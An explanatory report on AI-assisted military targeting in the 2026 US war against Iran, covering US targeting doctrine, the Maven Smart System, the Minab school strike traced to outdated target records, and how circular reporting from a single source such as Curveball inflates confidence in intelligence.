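# Reliability and accountability of AI-generated military intelligence drawn from classified sources

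## How secret intelligence becomes an AI-assisted target list

In military targeting, armed forces choose what to attack, rank the targets and match each one with a weapon or other means. They base these choices on intelligence, most of it secret, such as satellite images, drone video, radar signals and intercepted communications. In 2017 the United States began a programme to bring AI into this work. In 2026 its forces used AI on a large scale to help find and rank targets in the war against Iran.

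The software is usually an AI decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. Its outputs include target nominations, which are proposals to consider a place, an object or a person for attack. These nominations are hard to check because few people are allowed to see the underlying data and nobody can fully determine how the model used it. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls an opaque AI system inside a secret part of government a "double black box".

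Public evidence comes mostly from the United States and from Israel, whose army reportedly used a system named Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, an article from the London defence think tank RUSI, also lists China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the countries whose militaries use AI in targeting, but does not describe their systems. NATO has a common doctrine, the *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), but US procedure is the best documented.

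### From suspicion to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US doctrine manual, sets out six phases of targeting. A commander states objectives, staffs develop and rank targets, specialists work out which weapons would have the desired effect, the commander approves a list and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the attacks, and analysts assess the results. The phases can overlap, and the cycle repeats throughout an operation.

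The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, sets the priorities and decides who else may validate targets. The intelligence directorate on the commander's staff then decides which drone flights, satellite passes and intercepts come first. Analysts usually start with a whole system, such as an enemy's air defences or fuel supply, rather than a single building, and ask which parts matter most and which are vulnerable. A target has to perform some function for the enemy. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) gives an example from the Pentagon's standards, under which a front company that ships weapons for a terrorist network is a target, but the network itself is an adversary and not a target.

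Suppose analysts suspect that a warehouse holds missile parts. They open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages with the intelligence, planning data and legal information on that site, and add the warehouse to a list of sites that need more work. Once the folder meets the command's quality standards, the warehouse becomes a candidate target.

In target vetting, intelligence agencies check that the intelligence behind the proposal is accurate, for example that the warehouse really holds missile parts. They can also warn that a strike would deprive them of a source of information. Vetting is optional under the 2018 doctrine. The commander asks for it where there is a high risk that analysts have misjudged what a site is, or where a site may have both military and civilian uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies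 and take attention away from the riskiest cases. Even after vetting, the commander may still attack a target that the agencies doubt.

Target validation checks whether a target serves the commander's objectives and whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when and how troops may use force. A validation board or similar body normally does this, and the joint force commander bears final responsibility. If the target folder contains an error, the board can reason correctly from it and still approve the wrong building.

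A validated target goes on the joint target list or, if conditions apply (no cluster munitions, for example), on a restricted target list. Staff keep a separate no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. This list protects a school only if someone has recorded that the building is a school. An American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, and US intelligence maps apparently did not show that the building was a school, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The same intelligence directorate builds both the database of possible targets and the no-strike list, according to an account by Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* relayed in Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. One outdated record could therefore put a building in the target database and keep it off the no-strike list.

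Listing a target does not yet mean attacking it. The air, land, sea and special operations commanders nominate targets from the lists for a set period, often the next day's air operations. The doctrine therefore uses "nomination" both for the first proposal to study a site and for a commander's later request to strike it. Staff merge the commanders' requests into one ranked draft and mark the line where aircraft and munitions will probably run out.

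Specialists called weaponeers calculate which weapon to use, how many, and where each should land. Trained staff estimate the collateral damage, meaning the likely harm to civilians and their property. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law throughout but does not make the decision. The joint force commander approves, rejects or changes the ranked list, and orders go out to the units.

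Before firing, the unit has to identify the target and confirm that attacking it still makes sense. After the strike, analysts estimate the damage to the target, the weapons' performance and any collateral damage, and they may recommend a second attack. This assessment mostly concerns whether the strike achieved its purpose. If a targeted warehouse held only furniture, analysts would still count its destruction as a success unless someone re-examined why it was on the target list.

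### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

All of this describes deliberate targeting, in which staffs know of a target in time to put it into a plan. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or become available, too late for the current plan, which usually covers 24 hours. The difference is the time available, not whether the target can move, and the U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* warns against assuming that bunkers are deliberate targets and trucks are dynamic ones. For example, staffs can plan an attack on a known missile launcher long before anyone finds out where it is parked.

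Dynamic targeting has six quick steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To "fix" a target is to establish its identity and precise location. Operations staff still validate the target, but they do it during the "target" step. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same rigour as in deliberate targeting but accept less detail, provided the intelligence is enough to meet operational and legal requirements. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete nearly the whole sequence alone, with a much shorter approval process. The likely errors also differ, because a planned target may be based on a record that nobody has reopened for years, and a target of opportunity on a few minutes of video.

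### Who may see the intelligence

The United States classifies information as Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Officials mark documents paragraph by paragraph. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), for example, is unclassified, but some of its paragraphs carry the extra mark "For Official Use Only", which restricts distribution without making them classified.

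A clearance lets a person see some, but not all, of the information up to a given level. The most sensitive material is kept in compartments, which are open only to people approved for them, whatever their clearance. Compartments often protect a source or a method. For example, a single intercepted call may reveal which phone line an agency is tapping, so the agency shows the full report to a small group and gives everyone else a version with the origin removed. Under a further rule, called need-to-know, a person must also need the information for a particular task.

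These rules exist for good reasons, but they can keep targeting analysts from seeing a piece of information's provenance, the record of where it came from, when, and how people or software changed it. An analyst who opens the folder on the warehouse may read that the building holds missile parts but not be allowed to learn whether this came from a satellite, an informant or a misheard call.

Not everyone who can read a record can correct it. In 2016 the main US database of foreign military sites had a controlled section in which only the organisation responsible for a subject could create, update or delete entries. Others could submit a data change request for that organisation to review, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This arrangement protects the database from careless edits, but an officer who notices an outdated entry may have to wait for someone else to fix it.

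Secrecy also affects how the AI is trained. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, complains that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. It needs its own secure computers, which are expensive.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. It grew partly out of work in Afghanistan. According to Lawfare, Marine officer Drew Cukor helped US forces there start using Palantir's data software in 2011, and the records it combined showed that troops had raided one location at least 20 times. Cukor later became the first head of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to search drone video with AI. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018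 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make the system a program of record, which gives it a stable place in the budget. By then every US combatant command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is the fullest public description of the system. It comes from CSIS, a Washington think tank that reviewed unpublished Palantir documents. The system combines many streams of data into one map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief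 digital and AI officer, whose office runs the system, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that his teams had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours.

Computer vision, AI that detects and labels objects in images or video, supplies many of the possible targets. A detection appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. The user can select it, see which aircraft or other forces are nearby, compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the attack and watch the result. This work used to take several separate programs. Stanley spoke of "eight or nine" in March 2026, while Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the figure as "six, eight, ten", so the number is approximate.

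The system also contains large language models, which are AI models trained on text that can answer questions, summarise documents and draft reports. Users can ask the system questions in ordinary language, analyse uploaded documents, and build assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that language models can also find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections.

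Sources disagree about how much these models contribute to the choice of targets. Klare writes that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, allowed commanders to generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helped coordinate other components and did not itself recommend targets. Both accounts may be partly right. If a language model turns a commander's question into a search and the results into a ranked summary, it affects what the commander looks at first, even if another program did the ranking.

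Maven relied on Anthropic's Claude, the first leading model on the military's classified networks, until the company and the Pentagon fell out over limits on Claude's use. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". According to Michael, Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, confirmed the replacement in October. Neither man said publicly which model now does which task.

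The table sets the steps of targeting beside the AI functions that these sources describe.

| Step | Who acts | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Collection and analysis | Intelligence agencies, intelligence directorate | Merges data, labels objects in images, finds patterns |
| Nomination and ranking | Analysts, component commanders | Generates and ranks lists (Klare) |
| Vetting | Intelligence agencies, if the commander asks | No function on RUSI's list |
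| Validation and legal advice | Validation board, commander, lawyer | No function on RUSI's list |
| Choice of weapon | Weaponeers, collateral damage staff | Matches forces to targets, estimates collateral damage |
| Approval and strike | Commander, assigned unit | Presents options, passes on the order |
| Assessment | Analysts | Reviews damage reports, produces new lists (Klare) |

RUSI does not claim that its list is complete, and Stanley mentions AI agents on GenAI.mil, a separate Pentagon platform, that give guidance on the law of armed conflict. But the publicly documented functions are mostly for searching, matching and assessing damage. The two checks in the middle, target vetting and target validation, depend on people, who have to deal with whatever the faster steps produce. The word "validation" can cause confusion. CSIS says Maven's users "validate" the labels that AI attaches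 to images, meaning they confirm that a yellow box really contains, say, a truck. Target vetting and target validation address whose truck it is and whether an attack on it would be lawful.

### Claims about speed and scale

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, Mazol said at the conference that Harper covered. The U.S. Army announced work on a standard eight-hour course for operators in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*.

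The best-known claim about speed is that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. CSIS states this as fact, says Maven helped, and calls the figure ten times what was possible before. The RUSI paper refers to it as a claim. Neither names an official who made it. Later figures have clearer sources. On 8 April the White House reported more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. Stanley repeated the number to Congress in May, saying Maven and a companion data platform had "enabled" it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools let his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds.

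A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not show how long officers spent on each. Many of the first day's targets probably came from lists that staffs had built over months or years, and the published figures do not separate these from targets found after the war began. Stanley says in one part of his statement that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds", and in another that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours. He does not say which steps either measure includes, or whether the time for vetting and legal advice also fell.

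Evidence from exercises also points to faster targeting. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that a US Army corps with Maven and about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Like the strike counts, this comparison does not show how many of the targets were what the analysts believed them to be. Officials have published no comparable figures on that, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an outside analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

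### Reliability and accountability

Reliability depends on both how often a system's outputs are right and whether its users can tell when they are wrong. The second factor can matter more. Suppose two detectors each label 1,000 vehicles. The first makes 100 mistakes but gives 90 of them a low confidence score (the number that shows how strongly a model favours an output), so analysts who recheck every low score miss only 10. The second is more accurate overall, with 50 mistakes, but they all have scores as high as its correct answers, so the same analysts miss all 50, five times as many as with the first detector.

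Users also learn from experience where a tool tends to go wrong, and Scientific American notes that every AI model fails in its own ways. After the Pentagon replaced Claude, its operators may have been somewhat less able to spot a bad answer, at least for a while, even if the new model was better.

Accountability concerns who must explain a decision, to whom, and what consequences they face if the explanation is inadequate. A system can be reliable without accountability, or unreliable despite it. For example, a system could be right 99 times in 100 but keep no record of its reasons. If the one error led to a strike that killed a family, no officer could explain it and no inspector would have the clearance to ask. In another case, a commander could sign every nomination, keep every file open to inspectors and lose the command over a bad strike, while the system continued to mislabel three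 in ten vehicles.

The RUSI paper argues that automation does not remove accountability, and that commanders and analysts must answer for mistakes even when no person explicitly chose the target. Few governments would reject this principle. Applying it requires someone who is entitled to see the evidence, but the officer who has to explain a strike may be forbidden to show the person asking the intelligence behind it.

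## Stale and unconnected records: the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, at least one American missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The missile probably landed where officers had aimed it. Their data labelled the building as a military target, part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's paramilitary force. The school had been separate from the base for about ten years. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so the public account of the causes depends largely on anonymous officials who spoke to journalists.

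### From naval base to target

The school building was originally part of the naval base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a painted sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) found an outdoor play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. The school's exact opening date is unclear.

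An American analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the authoritative database that staffs use to develop targets. Bloomberg reported this in June 2026, in an article that the Los Angeles Times carried and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. A US official gave a similar account in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), saying that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the finding did not spread far enough among the military staffs and agencies, and the people who developed targets did not know of it.

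Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, according to The Decoder. In a July 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and asked what formal procedure analysts have for reporting doubts about a target (Kaine, 2026). Officials have not said what the reviewers looked at. If they read the target folder without checking a recent image, each review gave the old evidence a newer date and made the entry look better supported than it was.

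The entry was then used in preparations for war. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which collects intelligence on foreign militaries, keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy locations. Each has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its information up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the Minab site was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. In March, sources disagreed about how the record described the building. One said it was listed as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot target in the same area and was unsure whether officials had confused the two.

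The DIA passed its data to Central Command with a code that marked the school building as a military target, and officers there worked out the coordinates for the strike, according to people briefed on the inquiry's preliminary findings. When DIA data is old, officers are supposed to check it against satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The New York Times reported in March that investigators did not yet know why nobody had successfully checked the data.

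The age of the imagery does not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. A picture from about 2019 would have been taken after the fence and play area appeared, so the evidence may have been visible in the image the staff already had. In that case, the weak point was the comparison between the picture and the database label.

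Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported in July that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, senior commanders had bypassed warnings in military databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds, from the same CNN reporting, that the warnings appeared in the platform staffs use to develop targets and prompted users to verify the old information again.

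Target vetting might still have caught the error, but it is optional, and it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it. In the report that The Decoder summarises, a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. But three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the operation.

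### The deaths

The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning. Teachers in Minab began calling parents to come and collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. The provincial governor said the school was hit at about 10:45, but a teacher who survived remembered the first explosion at around 11:16, and a father waiting outside also said it came after 11:00. Some of the dead were parents who had come to the school because of the calls.

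Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) made the most detailed count, identifying 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. It puts the upper limit at 168 deaths and the number of injured between 95 and 111, according to the Associated Press. In April the prosecutor of Minab County announced a final toll of 156, made up of 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

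The higher figures are mostly from the first weeks. In March, Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, made up of 168 children and 14 teachers. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore for CNN, repeated that count. The prosecutor's announcement gave 168 as the earlier total for everyone killed, so state media may have mistaken a total for the number of children. The best-supported figure is 156 or 157, because it matches a list of names and because the Iranian prosecutor and an independent group reached almost the same number. Early counting was difficult because rescuers could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies.

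### Why the record stayed wrong

A stale record was correct when someone entered it but is now wrong because what it describes has changed. It is harder to find than a typing mistake or a misread photograph because it still matches its original source, so only new evidence can expose the error.

Such errors accumulate even if few places change each year. If one site in a hundred changes its use each year and nobody rechecks the records, nearly 10 per cent will be wrong after ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 96 on a list of 1,000 targets. The one per cent rate is only an assumption, and most of the 96 would not be schools. But US forces have used records this old. Some of their target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder.

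Stale data also led to a mistaken strike long before current AI systems. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA relied on old maps and mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin", according to The New York Times.

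Staffing and priorities seem to have mattered in Minab too. The DIA had focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy, so when the navy became a leading target in 2026, analysts had been watching many of its sites less closely. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the early Project Maven, said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. The no-strike list was also a weak safeguard. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that it was known to be out of date and that work on updating it stopped when Hegseth cut the office responsible.

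#### MIDB and MARS

The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the central database in this system, dates from the 1980s, and analysts still enter much of its information by hand. According to The Decoder, at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative target database, so a correction in one of them reaches the target record only if a person copies it over. Under the 2016 rules, that could also require a change request.

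MIDB is difficult to replace because hundreds of other applications, some of them old, draw on its data, and engineers have to test every link before they can switch MIDB off, according to OODA Loop. In 2018 the DIA began to develop a cloud-based successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which is meant to take in and combine far more data than MIDB can, with less typing.

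The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the project two years later. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) found that the existing database did not meet current needs. The DIA and the other organisations involved had identified policy, technical and operational risks to MARS, including the wide variety of data it would have to absorb. GAO called for a comprehensive plan to involve those organisations. This was sensible because a shared database improves only if the agencies holding the missing information agree to supply it.

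The completion date for MARS kept slipping. Inside Defense reported that Robert Ashley, the DIA's director when work on the system began, wanted a first working version within three years, preferably two. In November 2023 his successor, Scott Berrier, expected the full system in 2025, according to Executive Gov (2023). DefenseScoop reported that in October 2024 the agency was about to receive authority to run MARS on a classified network. Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* later gave early 2026 as the target, after which the agency would retire MIDB. The war began in early 2026, and in June the transition was years behind schedule.

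If MARS had been ready, it could have helped prevent the strike on the school by showing the 2019 note and the old entry, which contradicted each other, on one screen. Someone with the authority to change the entry would still have had to decide which was right. A program that simply preferred the official source could have kept the old label.

### What AI did in the Minab strike

The first reports in March 2026 mostly cleared AI. Officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, but that ordinary human error was more likely. A week later, Albergotti (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by the news site Semafor. The article's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, blamed the large human workforce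 that gathers intelligence and builds target lists in advance.

*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report that had a different emphasis. Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that investigators had found several causes: outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also lists reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the contributing causes.

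These accounts make different claims about what the Maven Smart System, or the Claude language model inside it, did.

| Source | What it claims Maven or Claude did |
|---|---|
| Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley, March, in Klare | Maven combined data into one picture of the battlefield, found the unit best placed to strike and generated courses of action |
| The New York Times, March | Claude did not directly create targets; it worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers |
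| Washington Post, March | Maven suggested targets for the campaign, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance |
| Albergotti, March | Maven can suggest targets and help rank them; the Minab compound probably came from a list built up over decades |
| The Decoder, citing earlier reports | Claude, within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day |
| Bloomberg, September, in Chennamkulath | Heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems was one of several failures behind the strike |
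| Bloomberg, in EconoTimes | Maven recommended the school site as a target |

The claim that Maven put forward this particular site appears only in the last row, which is a second-hand summary. The word "recommended" is also ambiguous. Maven may have analysed fresh data and classified the building as military, which would be an AI error in the usual sense. Or it may have retrieved an existing entry with a military label and ranked it high on a list. The second reading fits the other evidence better. A former senior defense official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades.

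If Maven did retrieve an old entry, the March and September accounts are largely compatible. People created the wrong label and failed to correct it, and software then presented the entry along with many others when officers had little time to examine each one. A ranking program given the label "Revolutionary Guard naval facility" should rank the site highly, and a language model's accurate summary of the record will repeat the mistake. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials likewise say that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

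Before Bloomberg's September report, several legal scholars had objected to how the debate was framed. Crootof (2026) argued in April that bad data had probably led to the strike and that AI makes such errors faster and more numerous. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) thought the public was focusing too narrowly on whether an AI had mistaken a school for a military target. In their view, AI can amplify existing intelligence failures without creating the bad information.

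This argument is plausible but hard to prove for one strike, because it depends on what Central Command would have done without Maven. A slower staff might have prepared 300 targets for the first day instead of 1,000, with more time for each, and might have postponed a minor naval building. However, President Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, so the site could have been on the shorter list too. Commanders can also rush without AI. The sources who described the bypassed warnings blamed haste at the start of the war, and the planners of the Belgrade strike made a similar mistake with paper maps.

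The September account deserves somewhat more weight on causes than the March ones. The March sources spoke when the inquiry was days or weeks old, while Bloomberg's sources described the findings after investigators had submitted a first version of their report. But all of the sources were anonymous, and officials may have had reasons to blame a machine or a rival agency. The logs could settle the matter by showing whether Maven listed the school, what data it displayed beside the entry, and whether the officer who approved the entry saw the warning about the data's age.

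David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. His view is consistent with Bloomberg's reporting, since a person can approve what a program recommends. Anthropic's chief executive did not know whether or how the company's software had been involved, according to Amnesty International USA.

### Would more AI have caught the error?

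Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts. He writes that a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. Reuters (2026) found archived copies of the school's official website, and the school also appeared in Iranian business listings. Soon after the attack, Amnesty and several news organisations confirmed that the building had been a school for years. They already knew which building to look up, but a program could run the same search for every site on a list.

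Computer vision could have compared an old image of the site with a new one. Such software can find changes like a fence, new entrances and a sports field. According to Albergotti's sources, the military already had this technology. Human reviewers check targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and they commonly send an image for computer analysis if they notice something odd. It is unclear whether anyone requested this analysis for Minab. The procedure is flawed because a reviewer with only outdated information has little reason to notice anything odd. A program that compared images for every target would not depend on a reviewer's suspicion.

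The extra work need not have been excessive. Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. If a program had compared old and new images of all of them and flagged one in ten, analysts would have had 550 cases to examine. At half an hour each, 28 analysts could have finished in a ten-hour day. The real share of flags could be much higher, since bases put up walls and sheds all the time. But the Israeli military says the two countries spent thousands of hours identifying sites before the war, so there was time to check planned targets.

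Existing performance figures do not measure how well this would work. In Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old, and they measure how well Maven identifies objects in single images, which is a different task from finding a new wall by comparing two pictures of the same place.

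A web search for a particular building could reveal that the military is interested in it, so a staff would do better to copy whole maps and directories onto its own network. Public maps can also be out of date, and an enemy could label a missile store as a school. For these reasons, the proposed automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps, which The Decoder describes, would flag conflicts and leave the decision to people.

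The case for more AI is weaker once a change has been flagged. An analyst had already found the change in 2019, about seven years before the strike, but the finding stayed in a tool with no link to the target database. A better detector connected to the same tool would have added another note that went unread. Commanders also went ahead despite a warning on the platform that its information was old. Automatic comparison would probably have raised an alarm about Minab, but it would have saved the school only if the alarm had reached the target record and someone had been required to respond.

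A stronger rule would have helped even without new AI. The database could block any target whose latest confirmed image is more than, say, 90 days old until a named analyst looks at a new one. Commanders would need a way to override the block in an emergency, and the system would record who used the override and why. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

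## How combined sources and AI summaries hide what a claim rests on

The record on the Minab school was wrong because it was out of date. A new record can also be wrong, and it is especially convincing when several reports appear to confirm it. Sometimes all of those reports rely on one person's account. An AI system that summarises or ranks them will then count the repeated claim as independent confirmation, unless somebody has recorded the original source of each report.

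### Curveball and the uranium documents

The best-known case predates current AI. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the United Nations Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He cited four human sources. The main one was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story.

German intelligence questioned Curveball and passed his statements to the DIA, which sent out almost 100 reports based on them in 2000 and 2001. An analyst who searched for mobile laboratories would have found many reports with different numbers and dates. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that nearly all the US intelligence on the laboratories came from this one man, whom the Germans had not let American officers question before the war.

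Another of Powell's four sources was an Iraqi major whom the DIA had identified as a fabricator in May 2002. The DIA did not attach the warning to his earlier report, and analysts used that report again in a national estimate five months later. Similarly, the 2019 note about the Minab school did not reach the target record.

Curveball was the single source behind many reports. In circular reporting, a claim passes from one organisation to others and comes back looking like independent confirmation. Something close to this happened with the claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Italian intelligence gave Washington the story, which came from forged documents. French intelligence seemed to support it, but the US Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2004 that the French had based their initial assessment on the same documents.

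### How a report loses its origin

Suppose an informant tells an American agency that the warehouse from the earlier example holds missile parts. The agency removes his name, his job and the date of the meeting, and attributes its report to "a source with access". The informant also talks to an allied service, which calls him "a local official". An army officer hears the informant's story and repeats it on the phone, and another agency intercepts the call. The target folder now has three reports from three agencies, obtained by two methods.

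Each agency has acted sensibly, but the secrecy rules make the shared origin hard to find. The officers who know the informant may not be allowed to read the intercept, and those who handle the intercept may not know he exists. The targeting analyst sees only the shortened versions.

Satellite images are more independent than this because the camera records only what is there, but people still decide where to point the satellite and what the picture shows. An image of crates is good evidence that they exist but weak evidence of what is in them, and an analyst who has read the informant's report is more likely to mistake ordinary crates for missile crates.

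Software now does much of the merging. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines satellite, radar and acoustic data, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Like Maven, it labels images and answers questions in plain English. The paper treats systems that process intelligence separately from those that nominate targets, because their problems differ. The distinction is useful, but a mistake made in processing intelligence can easily become an input to a system that nominates targets.

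A well-built platform keeps a link from the merged record to every report it used. The link helps with ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong date, but not with the informant, because it leads only to the shortened report. Palantir's documentation for the Maven Smart System, as CSIS summarises it, lists "machine-assisted disclosure" among six baseline capabilities, which presumably means help with deciding what to release to whom. If so, software may also increase the number of shortened versions in circulation.

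### Counting one source three times

The size of the resulting error is easy to calculate. Suppose analysts initially give the warehouse a 10 per cent chance of holding missile parts, or odds of 1 to 9, and each report is five times likelier to appear if the parts are there than if they are not. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by five, so three reports raise the odds to 125 to 9 and the probability to 125/134, or about 93 per cent.

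If all three reports repeat one informant, analysts can multiply the odds by five only once. The odds are then 5 to 9, a probability of 5/14, or about 36 per cent. With two separate origins, the probability would be 25/34, or about 74 per cent.

The factor of five is a judgement about the source. Curveball would have told his story whether or not the laboratories existed, so the right factor for him was one, and even a hundred reports from him should not have changed the probability.

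In practice, analysts often do not know whether reports share an origin. They might be tempted to take an average of 93 and 36 per cent, but that would be too high, because copies agree with each other far more often than independent reports do. Suppose a source would report the parts half the time if they were there and a tenth of the time if they were not, which keeps the factor at five. Suppose also that, before any report arrived, there was a 10 per cent chance that all three channels depended on one source. The three matching reports together then multiply the odds by

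(0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5³) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³) ≈ 15

and the probability is about 62 per cent. If the chance of a shared source was 50 per cent, the answer falls to 41 per cent. Even a modest suspicion of a common origin therefore removes much of the value of the second and third reports.

Analysts could correct for this without learning who the informant is. They need only know that two reports come from the same person, which agencies could show by giving each source an arbitrary code. The agencies would first have to find out that they share an informant. Some would also object that even a code gives too much away, since a reader could collect all the reports that carry it and work out who had access to everything in them.

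### The American rules on sources

According to the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, the Iraq estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass a law in 2004 requiring checks on how US intelligence agencies' products express uncertainty. The law also created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies. The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, traces the current analytic standards to this law.

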